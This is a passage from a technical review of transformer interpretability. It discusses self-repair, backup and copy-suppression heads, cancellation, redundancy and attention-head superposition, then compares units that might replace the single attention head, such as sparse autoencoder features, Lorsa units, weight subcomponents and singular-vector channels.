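where $D$ is the direct contribution removed, $R$ is the relief from copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

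They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead in each. The 410-million-parameter model compensated by about 0.55 logits, so the lead grew slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by about 0.38 logits. One reason is that copy-suppression heads ordinarily reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model could compensate less by reducing that suppression.

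In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their original outputs to see how much the heads' responses mattered. A negative number means the lead grew.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
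| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

An ordinary ablation of the 410M model would make the retrieval heads seem irrelevant. In the 12B model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits, although the net change in the attention heads' direct contributions was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in many heads may cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

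The trend towards less repair comes from one task built from sentence templates. The models studied are also old by current standards, as they are in most of the 2026 work on self-repair, so extrapolating the trend to the largest current models would be risky.

### Do backup heads switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the relevant components are already responding to the earlier signal in the ordinary run. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed those neurons' signal by degrees and measured the contribution of each later component $r$:

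$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The signal is normal at $\lambda = 1$, doesn't distinguish true from false at 0, and has the value for the opposite answer at −1. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight.

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5. The component contributes 0 in the ordinary run, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 1 when it is reversed. Someone who looked only at the ordinary run and one ablation would think the component had switched on, although its contribution changes in proportion to the change in the signal throughout.

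Of 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between with a median error of 9 per cent of the component's range. Most of these components aren't heads, but on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

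Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. That seems too strong, since a slope shows how much a component responds but not how, and "Copy Suppression" found different mechanisms in negative heads and backups. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because they had readable tokens about truth and falsehood. In their experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked. This needn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because reversing a signal doesn't have to shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head's output usually does.

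### Cancellation

McGrath and colleagues use a small example to show why an ablation that has no effect is ambiguous. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component we ablate and $f$ is everything that responds to it. If $f = -x$, the output is always zero and $x$ has no net effect on it. If $f$ is zero in the ordinary run but replaces $x$ when $x$ is missing, then $x$ normally supplies the entire output. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases.

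A head's large direct contribution also doesn't show how much deleting the head would change the output. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score of "Mary" and a later head subtracts 1.5. If the later head subtracts 1.5 regardless of what the first one does, deleting the first lowers the score by 2. If it subtracts only because the first head promoted "Mary", deleting the first lowers the score by 0.5. Before the deletion, both heads' contributions and token lists are the same in either case.

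Much of what very small components contribute to a prediction cancels out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits each prediction into contributions from single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution. For a net contribution of 10 logits, that means about 80 in favour and 70 against. Whole heads should cancel less, because opposing channels within a head have already been added together.

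Whole layers also partly cancel each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. If the two output vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Scaling up a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition depends on what the earlier layer wrote.

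Feed-forward blocks do most of this cancelling, while attention layers tend to reinforce one another. A head's token list in one of these models may therefore include tokens whose scores a feed-forward block lowers again almost immediately. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so the many studies of GPT-2's heads may make newer models seem simpler than they are in this respect.

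### Redundancy

Suppose two heads can each raise the answer's logit by 2, but the second writes only if the first hasn't. Deleting either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 2. Direct attribution credits the whole increase to the first head, while ablating one head at a time shows no effect for either.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing GPT-2 small's three name movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The paper also proves that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head when each head is measured only in the intact model. Better token lists or single-head ablations would not help in such a case.

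To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result isn't just a reaction to damage in general. When they removed the name movers but froze the heads they had found, the lead fell sharply. The ranking still contains false positives, because there are only eight backups among 141 candidates.

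Redundancy can also affect well-known types of head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each model and, separately, the larger group of connected heads they belong to. Ablating the five alone had an effect of only 4.7 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large, which the study attributes to compensation.

Four other models showed the opposite pattern. The effect of the five heads plus the effect of the rest of their group was well over the effect of the whole group. This would be expected if the heads form a chain. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so deleting either one could remove the whole behaviour, and adding the two effects would then count the same loss twice.

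Redundancy isn't universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the connections that models use to represent whether something is alive, removed the ones it found, and searched again. The second search found almost nothing in any of four models, though it would have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

### Attention-head superposition

Attention-head superposition makes single heads harder to interpret than redundancy does, because redundant heads still do recognisable jobs. In superposition, a model has more attention behaviours than heads, so it spreads some behaviours over several heads and uses each head for more than one behaviour.

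A small invented example extends the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Two heads can attend to "keep", and when they do, they write these scores:

| Token | Head A | Head B | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| mind | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| bay | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| change | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Head A attends to "keep" from "in", head B attends to it from "at", and both attend to it from "the". Together they complete "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep the change". Head A's list of top tokens suggests that it promotes "mind", and head B's suggests that it promotes "bay", but "change" is at the top of neither list. Ablating head A after "keep the" makes "bay" the top prediction, which would be hard to understand from either list alone.

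Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used a toy model in 2023 to suggest that attention heads can be in superposition, but according to Chughtai and colleagues, Jermyn's group later decided that the model wasn't quite an example of it. A constructed case from 2024 is clearer because it puts five known attention behaviours into two heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites this case as direct evidence, although the case only shows that such an arrangement is possible.

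*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains small attention models on several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, a model learns a separate pair of heads for each task, one positive and one negative. In a model with three heads and two tasks, one head was negative for one task and positive for the other.

Chughtai and colleagues hoped to find superposition in how language models recall facts, but they didn't find a clear case. They point to groups of heads that seem to do the same thing, such as multiple induction heads or name movers in one model. This is weak evidence of superposition, since heads that were simply redundant would look the same.

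More specific evidence comes from methods that don't start from heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds a direction in an attention layer's output that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads each account for more than 10 per cent of its variation. When the direction is strongly active, over 95 per cent of the variation comes from earlier "Which" tokens, so the three heads carry the same information. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention*, about a quarter of the learned attention units are spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components without regard to head boundaries, and finds that the components in attention layers, including the ones used to attend to the previous token, usually span several heads.

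These figures depend on how each method divides up the layer, and a different method could find fewer shared units. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests behaviour instead. In the small model it studies, heads in the second layer put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention while the others were active often made the model worse. The other heads may have adapted to its apparent imprecision, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

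### Testing heads together

Ablating heads in groups can reveal redundant heads, but there are too many groups to try them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid searching every group by starting from a known set, and their method also did better than random choices in eight models other than GPT-2. But someone has to find that set first, and ablating one head at a time won't reveal it if every head in it has a perfect backup.

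We can also learn little about individual heads from a result for a group. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removes sets of heads until a model shows a chosen language impairment. In the 50 sets with more than one head, removing any one head was not enough to cause the impairment, but the search guarantees this because it adds a second head only if no single head suffices. A more informative test restored the removed heads. Across all the sets, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 items correctly with the heads removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all of them restored.

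The effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zeroing the output tends to change the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalisation while ablating.

Ahmad and colleagues add that zero isn't a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The neutral point is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 moves it twice as far from neutral as the false statement does. On their scale, this is $\lambda = -2$. Replacing the value with an average is roughly neutral over many prompts, but not on each one. A value from a random prompt carries any signal that prompt had, so one needs values from many prompts.

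Measuring direct and total effects together shows how much the rest of the model compensates. Gupta and colleagues' formula also shows which group of components compensates. Neither method reveals opposing changes within a group or explains why the components respond.

Superposition is harder to deal with because ablation still removes whole heads. In the "keep" example, removing both heads stops the model from promoting "change" after "keep the", but it also removes the support for "mind" and "bay", so no choice of heads to ablate would isolate "keep the change".

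## What can be read in place of single heads?

Several research groups have tried units smaller than a head, most of which can span more than one head. Most of these methods find the units in an already trained model, but one changes the architecture so that training produces readable value vectors.

### Features of an attention layer's output

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Gould and colleagues used on feed-forward outputs, for each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Its input is the layer's twelve mixed value vectors laid end to end, before the output matrix:

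$$\begin{bmatrix} r^1 & r^2 & \cdots & r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_m f_m d_m + b + \text{error}$$

The directions $d_m$, called features, are fixed after training. The coefficients $f_m$ depend on the text, and at any given position most of them are zero. Using all twelve heads at once allows a feature to be spread over several of them.

Each head has its own 64 entries in the long vector, so the researchers could trace a feature back to its heads. They cut the feature's vector $d_m$ into twelve slices, one per head, and divided the length of each slice by the sum of all twelve lengths. If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and zero in the rest, 57 per cent of it is attributed to the first head and 43 per cent to the second. These shares are only a rough guide, because value vectors have no fixed scale, and a head with larger value vectors would probably have longer slices.

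On a particular prompt, a feature can also be traced to source positions. The autoencoder computes $f_m$ by taking the dot product of its input with a learned vector $w_m$, and setting negative results to zero. With $w_m$ cut into slices in the same way, and leaving out biases,

$$f_m = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; v^h_j \cdot w^h_m\right)$$

Each term is one source position's contribution through one head. The arithmetic is the same as in direct logit attribution, with a feature in place of a token.

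The feature can be read as tokens by multiplying each slice by its head's block of $W_O$, adding the results and applying $U$. In a two-layer model, one feature has "board" as its top token. It is active when a token that was earlier followed by "board" occurs again, as when "black" appears a second time in a text about a blackboard. In a million tokens, 68 places fitted this pattern without activating the feature. Often, another token was even more likely to come next in these places. The researchers found hundreds of similar features, each for a different next token.

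In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features are active at an average position, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the version rebuilt from its features recovers between 76 and 99 per cent of the loss, on a scale where zeroing the output scores 0. If zeroing raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, recovering 80 per cent would mean a loss of 3.1. The scale is generous because zeroing a layer does a lot of damage. The researchers could interpret about 80 per cent of a random sample of features. They also tried one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model, where they could interpret 66 per cent. There, the rebuilt output recovered 75 per cent of the loss with 90 features active.

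### What the features showed about GPT-2 small's heads

The researchers then read the ten features with the largest shares for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two jobs. The estimate depends on people recognising what ten features have in common, so a head with a single abstract job could easily look as if it had several.

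They confirmed the result for one head without using the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time on prompts for each task, and ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

The features also revealed a difference between two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The main features of 5.1 are active only when at least two tokens in a row have occurred before. On repeated random tokens, 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the expected token when one preceding token matched, and more than 0.7 when several did. Head 5.5 already put 0.7 of its attention there when only one matched. The researchers then took real text where two tokens matched and replaced the earlier of the two in the repeat. The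 average attention of 5.1 to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 was still 0.43.

Wang and colleagues found that in the Mary-and-John task the model uses a signal about where the repeated name first occurred, but they did not find what the signal consists of. Later work found that removing any of three features in layer 5 reduced the lead of the correct name. All three are active on a repeated name that had earlier come just before or after "and". So the model may record which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its position in the sentence.

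To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text before and between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its lead, measured against zeroing those outputs. With prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43 per cent. The word "and" therefore matters, though the 43 per cent suggests that the model can also tell the names apart in some other way, or that "alongside" partly works as a substitute.

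### Thousands of narrow heads

An autoencoder feature doesn't have an attention pattern of its own, since it may combine several heads that attend to different places. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* proposes a replacement for the whole attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, in which every unit has a pattern. A Lorsa unit works like a head whose value vector is a single number:

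$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot w_V), \qquad \text{output} = z_i\, w_O$$

Here $w_V$ and $w_O$ are vectors instead of matrices. Each unit always writes along the same direction, so $w_OU$ gives it one fixed list of tokens, and the text determines only how strongly it writes. Training fits the units' combined output to the real layer's output, with only the units with the largest $z_i$ active at each position.

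| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Groups of 64 or 128 units share their query and key weights, so the model has far fewer attention patterns than units. The researchers would have preferred a small QK matrix for each unit, but performance dropped when they reduced its size.

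One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for a single word, "you". When the current token, such as "thank" or "with", also comes right before an earlier "you", the unit attends to that "you" and raises the scores of several forms of the word. Two of the model's original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to this unit. Both are induction heads that are not specific to "you". Other units continue last names, predict the next number, or suppress a word that has already occurred.

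When Llama-3.1-8B is given "36+62=", several units work together on the sum, and three of them carry information about the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. None of them represents 36 on its own, but 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions, so one has to read the units together to recover it.

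Lorsa units don't seem to be much easier to interpret than autoencoder features. A language model wrote descriptions of both, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted activity. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in 15. Most Lorsa units and most autoencoder features are inactive, which wastes most of the computation. The two methods tend to have large errors on the same tokens, and the errors point in similar directions, so both probably miss some of the same things. Early attempts to find Lorsa units that work together through query or key composition failed.

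### Splitting the weights

The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies to a model's weights instead of its activations. The researchers trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. They then wrote each weight matrix, apart from the embedding and unembedding, as a sum of simple parts that they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c p_c^\top s_c$$

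Like a pair of singular vectors, a subcomponent reads one direction, $p_c$, and writes another, $s_c$. But a matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, their directions needn't be perpendicular, and one subcomponent can cover all the heads in a layer.

Training chooses the subcomponents by their effect on the model's predictions. For each position in a text, a separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalise any change in the predictions. They pick some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the predictions most. A subcomponent with importance 0 should therefore be removable, wholly or partly, however much of the other unimportant ones is also removed.

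About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position. The original model's loss is 2.71. It rises to 2.84 with random partial removal, and to 2.99 when every subcomponent is multiplied by its importance. The original model reached a loss of 2.99 after only about 9 per cent of its training, so this increase is larger than it looks. The decomposition is also not robust to a deliberate search for the worst combination. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

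In the model's second attention layer, head 1 puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so it would normally be called a previous-token head. The decomposition suggests that this behaviour is shared across the layer rather than specific to head 1. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed at almost every position, raise attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

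The researchers also asked whether these heads all carry the same information. The subspaces that the heads read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and those they write to overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The researchers call these differences from chance very weak. The heads are therefore probably not making several copies of the same information. However, random subspaces of this size do overlap to some extent, so the evidence is too weak to support the paper's heading, which describes the heads' subspaces as non-overlapping.

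The same query subcomponent is also involved in a second behaviour, with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes heads attend to these boundaries at different distances. Head 4 attends many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend only a few tokens back. In head 1, the main effect seems to be that boundary tokens attend to themselves. A third behaviour, which detects phrases like "it is" and "there is", occurs mostly in heads 3 and 5.

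After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586, but removing one subcomponent of the last layer's output matrix makes "his" the top prediction. The researchers also searched for small sets of subcomponents that could produce "her" on their own. A set of six gave it a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and suggested a simple explanation involving a female noun and a verb that takes an object. But when the other subcomponents were partly restored in the combination that lowered the probability most, it fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443. A small set that produces the right answer can therefore leave out most of what the model relies on, and the same could be true of a small set of heads.

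The study interprets subcomponents mainly by the texts where they are important and by their influence on one another. A subcomponent of $W_O$ writes along a single direction, so it could also be read through $U$.

### Singular vectors as channels

A head's own singular vectors provide small units without any training. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* treats a head as a set of channels that open when the right directions are present at both positions. Call the paired singular vectors of the QK matrix $a_m$ and $b_m$, with singular values $\lambda_m$, and those of the OV matrix $c_n$ and $d_n$, with singular values $\omega_n$. The attention score, before scaling, and the length of the vector that source position $j$ can send are then

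$$\sum_m \lambda_m (x_i \cdot a_m)(x_j \cdot b_m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_n \omega_n^2\,(x_j \cdot c_n)^2}$$

The second formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem, since the $d_n$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A lot of information passes only if the destination contains $a_m$ and the source contains both its partner $b_m$ and some $c_n$ with a large singular value. If $\lambda_1$ is 5, the destination contains 2 of $a_1$ and the source contains 3 of $b_1$, this pair adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 to the score. It also adds 30 if the amounts are −2 and −3, so a pair can detect two unrelated matches, one for each sign. If the source contains none of the $c_n$, the head attends to it but writes nothing from it.

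A language model described the directions that each head in Llama-3.2-1B reads, based on the texts that activate them most. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which texts activate the direction. The measure, F1, combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of active texts that the description found. Random guessing would score 0.143. These are some of the descriptions for head 25 in layer 11, in shortened form:

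| Direction | Description | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query, second pair | Festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| Key, second pair | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Value, second direction (reversed) | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| Query, first pair | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| Key, first pair | "Inc", file extensions, and abbreviations such as NY | 0.67 |

In a text about Halloween, this head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting the second singular value of its QK matrix to zero disrupted that attention. The first pair of singular vectors seems to do something unrelated, so "Halloween head" would describe only part of what the head does.

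The paper warns against concluding from the high scores that the directions are meaningful, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Many of the singular vectors also scored zero, perhaps because their role is too abstract to recognise from words. The intervention is better evidence, but it shows an effect on attention scores, not on the model's predictions. The descriptions cover what a head looks for and what it reads, but not the tokens it writes, which have to be read separately by projecting the $d_n$.

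### Value vectors that are readable by design

*Legible-by-Construction* proposes to give each number in a value vector a fixed scale and a meaning of its own, with one addition to the standard head:

$$v = \sigma(xW_V)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, so each can act as a detector of how strongly some property is present at the source position. The output matrix stays unrestricted, and the number of parameters doesn't change.

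During training, a penalty on the sum of the values encourages detectors to stay off most of the time, and a penalty on $v(1-v)$ pushes each value towards 0 or 1. With ordinary value vectors, a model could reduce the first penalty without turning detectors off, by shrinking $W_V$ and enlarging $W_O$ to match. The sigmoid prevents this because its output is close to 0 only when the detector is off.

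An earlier version of the design instead restricted what a head writes, tying its output to the vocabulary so that every head's output could be read as tokens. But the heads stopped responding to the text and learned to write the same vector everywhere, which only made common words more likely. Detectors in the later design are therefore interpreted by the words that activate them, not by reading their output as tokens.

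The experiments used 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Depending on the variant and the penalties, 38 to 62 per cent of the detectors varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. About half of these, or only a fifth to a third of all detectors, had a clear meaning. One responded to words like "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "businesses" and "taxes". Clear detectors were more common in deeper layers.

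The paper reports performance on a par with an ordinary model, but this doesn't hold on every measure. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 25.4 per cent and a perplexity of 109. The model with the sigmoid in every head and both penalties did worse, with an accuracy of 23.1 per cent and a perplexity of 146. A variant that restricted only half the heads, and built their values from pairs of detectors combined by logical operations, did better than the ordinary model, with an accuracy of 27.3 per cent and a perplexity of 94. The researcher trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

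In a model that also had redesigned feed-forward blocks, 64 to 69 per cent of the attention detectors hardly varied with the text, mainly in the shallow layers. When this model predicts "worst" after "It was the best of times, it was the", the largest contribution from any head is 0.77 logits, compared with 2.14 from a feed-forward unit. Making the heads readable didn't reveal much about this prediction because they contributed little to it.

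### Comparing the units

| Unit | Accuracy of the reconstruction | Evidence from interventions | What can be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | 76–99% of loss recovered, one layer at a time | Removing three features reduced the lead of the right name | Tokens written, with the heads and positions responsible |
| Lorsa unit | Approximate, with errors like the autoencoders' | Path patching picked out units for known tasks | Tokens written, and an attention pattern |
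| Weight subcomponent | Loss of 2.84–3.02 instead of 2.71, with most matrices replaced | Removing one changed "her" to "his" | Texts where it is important |
| Singular vector | Exact if all 64 are kept | Zeroing one value changed a head's attention scores | Texts that activate it, and tokens written |
| Bounded value channel | No reconstruction, but a different model | Contribution to a prediction measured, not removed | Texts that activate it |

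The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the weight decomposition already covers every layer, while the autoencoders' errors would build up if they replaced all twelve layers of GPT-2 small at once. Being exact also doesn't make a unit useful, since any set of 64 perpendicular directions would reproduce a head's output as well as its singular vectors do.

Autoencoder features and Lorsa units have more specific token lists than heads, partly because each is defined to write along a single direction. Its list therefore can't change with the text, whereas an induction head may promote "you" in one sentence and "board" in the next. It is harder to show that the model itself uses these directions separately. The best evidence comes from predictions, such as those about heads 5.1 and 5.5, that held up in experiments that didn't use the features or units.

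### The case for keeping the head

Heads divide an attention layer's output exactly, without training or an error term, and they don't depend on how many units a researcher decides to learn. That dependence can be a serious problem with learned units. When the weight-decomposition researchers increased the number of units available to methods that replace feed-forward blocks, the number in use grew almost in proportion, because existing units had split into narrower ones. Their own decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents regardless of how many were available.

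The head also seems to be a natural unit for deciding where to attend. Lorsa worked worse with smaller QK matrices, and the researchers describe a group of its units with shared query and key weights as almost the same as an ordinary head with a limit on how many value dimensions can be active. Roughly three quarters of Lorsa's units aren't spread over several of the original heads, and for those the head is still the right thing to study, even if it contains several units.

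Smaller units can also hide a general rule. The description of an induction head applies even to words that nobody has tested the head on. The autoencoders represent the same behaviour as hundreds of features, each for a single word, such as "board". Each feature has a clearer token list than the head, but none of them shows that the head would do the same with a new word.
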